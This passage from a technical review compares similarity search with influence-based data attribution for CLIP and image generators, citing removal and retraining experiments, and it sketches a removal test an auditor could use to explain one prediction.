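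Park and colleagues found a similar pattern with text, where a language model depended most on passages other than those that best supported its answers. They looked for the training passages that had taught the model particular facts. BM25, a standard search method based on matching words, was much better than TRAK at finding passages that stated the facts. But removing the passages BM25 ranked highest lowered the model's accuracy on those facts by only 10%, and removing all the passages labelled as stating the facts lowered it by 12%. Removing the passages TRAK ranked highest lowered it by 34%.

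The gap may not be the same size on LAION as on MS COCO. MS COCO has clean captions and only about 100,000 training images, so 400 pairs may include most of those relevant to a target. In LAION-400M, thousands of other pairs might make up for the removed ones, so both kinds of removal would probably have less effect.

### The case for similarity

Similarity search takes so little compute that it would be useful even if it were only moderately accurate. Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, note that some of the best attribution methods need as many as 300,000 trained models. They instead retrieve the nearest training images using an encoder trained on images without labels. They report that this matched or beat the leading methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with a fraction of the compute, and conclude that visually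 similar training images affect a prediction most.

This result is hard to reconcile with that of Park and colleagues, who also tried similarity on image classifiers and found that it couldn't meaningfully predict the effect of changing the training data. The choice of encoder and the choice of test may each explain part of the disagreement. Either way, Singla and colleagues' result is about classifiers trained on labels. A very similar training image usually has the same label as the test image, so its influence is usually positive, but a similar image in LAION can have any caption.

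In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023) created cases in which they knew one cause in advance. They fine-tuned an image generator on a single photograph of an object, or on a few pictures in one style, and then used it to generate new images. They trained more than 18,000 models this way and generated over 4 million images. An attribution method should rank the fine-tuning pictures above a million random images from LAION-400M.

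By chance, a fine-tuning picture would be in the top ten about once in 100,000 tries. Ordinary encoders found 19% to 55% of these pictures for objects and 17% to 23% for styles. SSCD, the copy detector, did much worse than general encoders such as DINO (a predecessor of DINOv2) and CLIP, because the generated images often looked very different from the originals. A copy detector is therefore a poor choice for finding influential pairs.

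Wang and colleagues moderately improved the encoders by training one extra layer to bring each generated image closer to the picture it was based on. On the same test cases, *Unsupervised Synthetic Image Attribution* (2026) reports that this kind of tuning raised the share of pictures found in the top five from 30.8% to 34.7% for the MoCo encoder. Switching to DINO without tuning helped almost as much, raising the share to 34.5%.

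These tests favour similarity because fine-tuning gives the chosen picture an unusually large influence. They also measure only whether a search finds that picture, not whether the other top results had any influence. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 unrelated images instead of one, an encoder's results on their main test predicted its performance less well. They warn that measuring visual similarity "is not equivalent to attributing data influence."

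### Recent comparisons on image generators

Most newer comparisons study diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. These studies use CLIP as a search tool and try to explain the generator's behaviour. Their results suggest how much similarity can miss, but they don't measure influence on CLIP's predictions. Among other differences, a diffusion model's loss doesn't use the other images in a batch as wrong answers, as CLIP's does.

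Liu, Serrà and colleagues (September 2026) report the most thorough check in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*. They trained generators on three datasets and produced 20 images with each. For each generated image, they used each attribution method to select the 2% of training images it ranked as most influential. They removed all of those at once, retrained, and generated the 20 images again from the same noise. They also retrained after removing random images.

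Removing the influential images should make the new pictures differ more from the originals than removing random images does. The table shows how reliably this happened. A value of 0.5 means no better than random removal, and 1 means perfect separation. The times are for preparing the MS COCO training images on one H100 GPU.

| Method | Kind | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 (paintings) | MS COCO | Preparation |
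|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | similarity | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 | 277 seconds |
| DINO | similarity | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 | 37 seconds |
| DAS | gradients | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 | 38 hours |
| MUCS | unlearning | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 | none |
| TID | gradients | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 | 6.4 hours |
| TIDE | embedding trained to imitate TID | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 | 10 hours |

MUCS needs no preparation, but it must fine-tune the generator for every image it explains. TID also repeats much of its computation for each new image. TIDE does most of its computation once and then handles each image in milliseconds, nearly as fast as an ordinary similarity search.

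Similarity did better than random removal on all three datasets, but much worse than the best methods on the first two. On MS COCO, the only one of the three with captions, DINO did almost as well as DAS and MUCS.

The comparison is somewhat biased against CLIP similarity, which tended to select the same training images for several of the 20 pictures and so removed fewer images overall. On ArtBench-10, it removed 21% of the training set, compared with 28.5% for TID and 33% for the random control. Removing fewer images should change the generated pictures less. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since TID also removed fewer images than the random control and still scored 0.889.

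Liu and colleagues also looked at the images each method ranked highest. For a generated skateboarding scene, every method chose skateboarding scenes, including the methods that did badly after retraining. A plausible list of neighbours is therefore poor evidence that a method found the images that caused the output.

*GUDA* (2026) compares methods for tracing a generated image to a group of training images. Average CLIP similarity to each group could rank the groups about as well as other methods, but it was typically worse at identifying the group most responsible for the image.

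A nearest-neighbour search can still supply candidates for a slower attribution method. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes an embedding trained to imitate a slow method based on unlearning. The candidates for its training examples came from each image's nearest neighbours, and the paper reports no significant loss in performance from this shortcut. Training the ranking model took about one GPU-hour for MS COCO and six for Stable Diffusion.

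### An influence function for the contrastive loss

*Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* (2024) introduces ECIF, a method for CLIP-style models. It estimates each training pair's effect both as a correct match and as a source of incorrect matches for the other pairs in its batch.

The second effect should depend on how plausible the wrong answer is. If CLIP gives a wrong image a probability of 0.2 for some caption, deleting that image from the options lowers the loss by $-\ln(1-0.2)$, or about 0.22. If the probability is 0.001, the loss falls by about 0.001. The fall roughly equals the probability. The formula printed in the paper uses the inverse of the probability, which would give the most weight to the least plausible wrong answers. This looks like a mistake, and anyone who uses ECIF should check which version the code computes.

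ECIF was tested on CLIP ViT-B/16 models fine-tuned on small classification datasets. Retraining without a random 10% of the Food101 training examples gave an accuracy of 84.93%. ECIF's estimate of the retrained model scored 84.87% and took about a tenth of the time. But this is an easy test, because removing random examples hardly changes these models.

It is less clear whether ECIF finds the examples that matter. Models retrained without the 10% of examples it ranked most valuable scored 84.80% on Food101, compared with 84.93% after random removal. On a set of flower photographs, the scores were 68.23% and 68.16%, respectively. The paper describes these differences as significant, but they are too small to distinguish from variation between runs. Removing larger shares, up to 30%, did steadily lower accuracy on Food101, from 84.7% to 84.1%.

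*Dissecting Representation Misalignment* also traces individual mistakes to training pairs. Some pairs, such as those with the wrong caption, change the model so much that they get high influence scores for nearly every test image. To correct for this, ECIF ranks pairs by their effect on the mistake relative to the total change they make to the weights. The pairs it found tended to share shapes or textures with the misclassified images. The main experiments don't show whether removing those pairs would have corrected the mistakes, and they compare ECIF with random removal rather than with nearest neighbours.

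That leaves the MS COCO experiment as the best comparison of similarity and influence for CLIP. No one seems to have published a similar one for a model trained on LAION.

### A removal test for one prediction

An auditor can combine the speed of a search with the stronger evidence from retraining:

1. Retrieve about 1,000 candidates, using the test image, the class prompts and the class names in captions. Keep all copies of a picture together.
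2. Train a few small CLIP models on data that includes the candidates, and check that they make the same prediction as the model under study.
3. Re-rank the candidates with an influence estimate such as TRAK.
4. Choose two groups of equal size to remove, the top-ranked candidates and a set of matched controls.
5. Retrain several times without each group.
6. Report the difference between the two results and its uncertainty.

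If the small models make a different prediction, the test can't explain the original one. The small training set also needs plenty of other pairs that name the two classes. Without them, nothing could replace the candidates, and the candidates' influence would look much larger than it was in the full training set. Repeating the test with twice as much data would show whether that influence shrinks with more substitutes.

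The controls should match the candidates in everything except what the auditor wants to test. If the candidates are drawings of retrievers whose captions name the breed, the controls should be other drawings of retrievers with similar captions and the same number of copies, but with low influence scores. A random control is also useful, as in the pruning experiments. The table gives invented results for a test sketch of a retriever.

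| Pairs removed | Average margin of "dog" over "cat" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.030 |
| 400 random pairs | 0.030 |
| 400 other drawings of retrievers | 0.027 |
| 400 top-ranked drawings of retrievers | 0.021 |

Removing the top-ranked drawings lowers the margin by 0.009. Removing any 400 drawings of retrievers would lower it by about 0.003, so only 0.006 is due to these particular drawings. CLIP still predicts "dog" in every case, so the drawings strengthened the prediction but weren't necessary for it.

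The number of runs depends on how much the margin varies between them. If it has a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the auditor wants a good chance (about 80%) of detecting a difference $d$, each version needs roughly

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

runs. With $\sigma$ at 0.005 and $d$ at 0.006, that is 11 runs. The 95% interval for the difference would then be about 0.002 to 0.010, which excludes zero but leaves the size uncertain. With three runs per version, an effect of this size would usually be lost in the noise.

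The four versions in the table need 44 training runs. Abbas and colleagues used 11,541 GPU-hours to train CLIP on 440 million pairs. If GPU time is proportional to the number of pairs, a run on one million pairs takes about 26 GPU-hours, and all 44 take about 1,150. Testing many predictions together takes less GPU time. Liu and colleagues removed the pairs chosen for 20 images at once, but the test for each image then also removed the pairs chosen for the other 19.

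The auditor should retrain with new random seeds and shouldn't use the models that produced the influence scores as the baseline. Those scores partly reflect chance features of those models, so reusing the models could exaggerate the difference between the baseline and the retrained models.

It also helps to measure the margin on other sketches of retrievers. If it fell by the same amount on those, that would mean the removed pairs taught CLIP about drawings of retrievers in general, not something specific to the test sketch.

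An auditor who doesn't have the compute to retrain the model can fine-tune the existing one on the candidates and on the controls, and compare how much the prediction changes. This takes much less computation, but it tests whether the candidates can change the prediction now, not whether they caused it. A model that has learned all it can from a picture may hardly change when it trains on that picture again.
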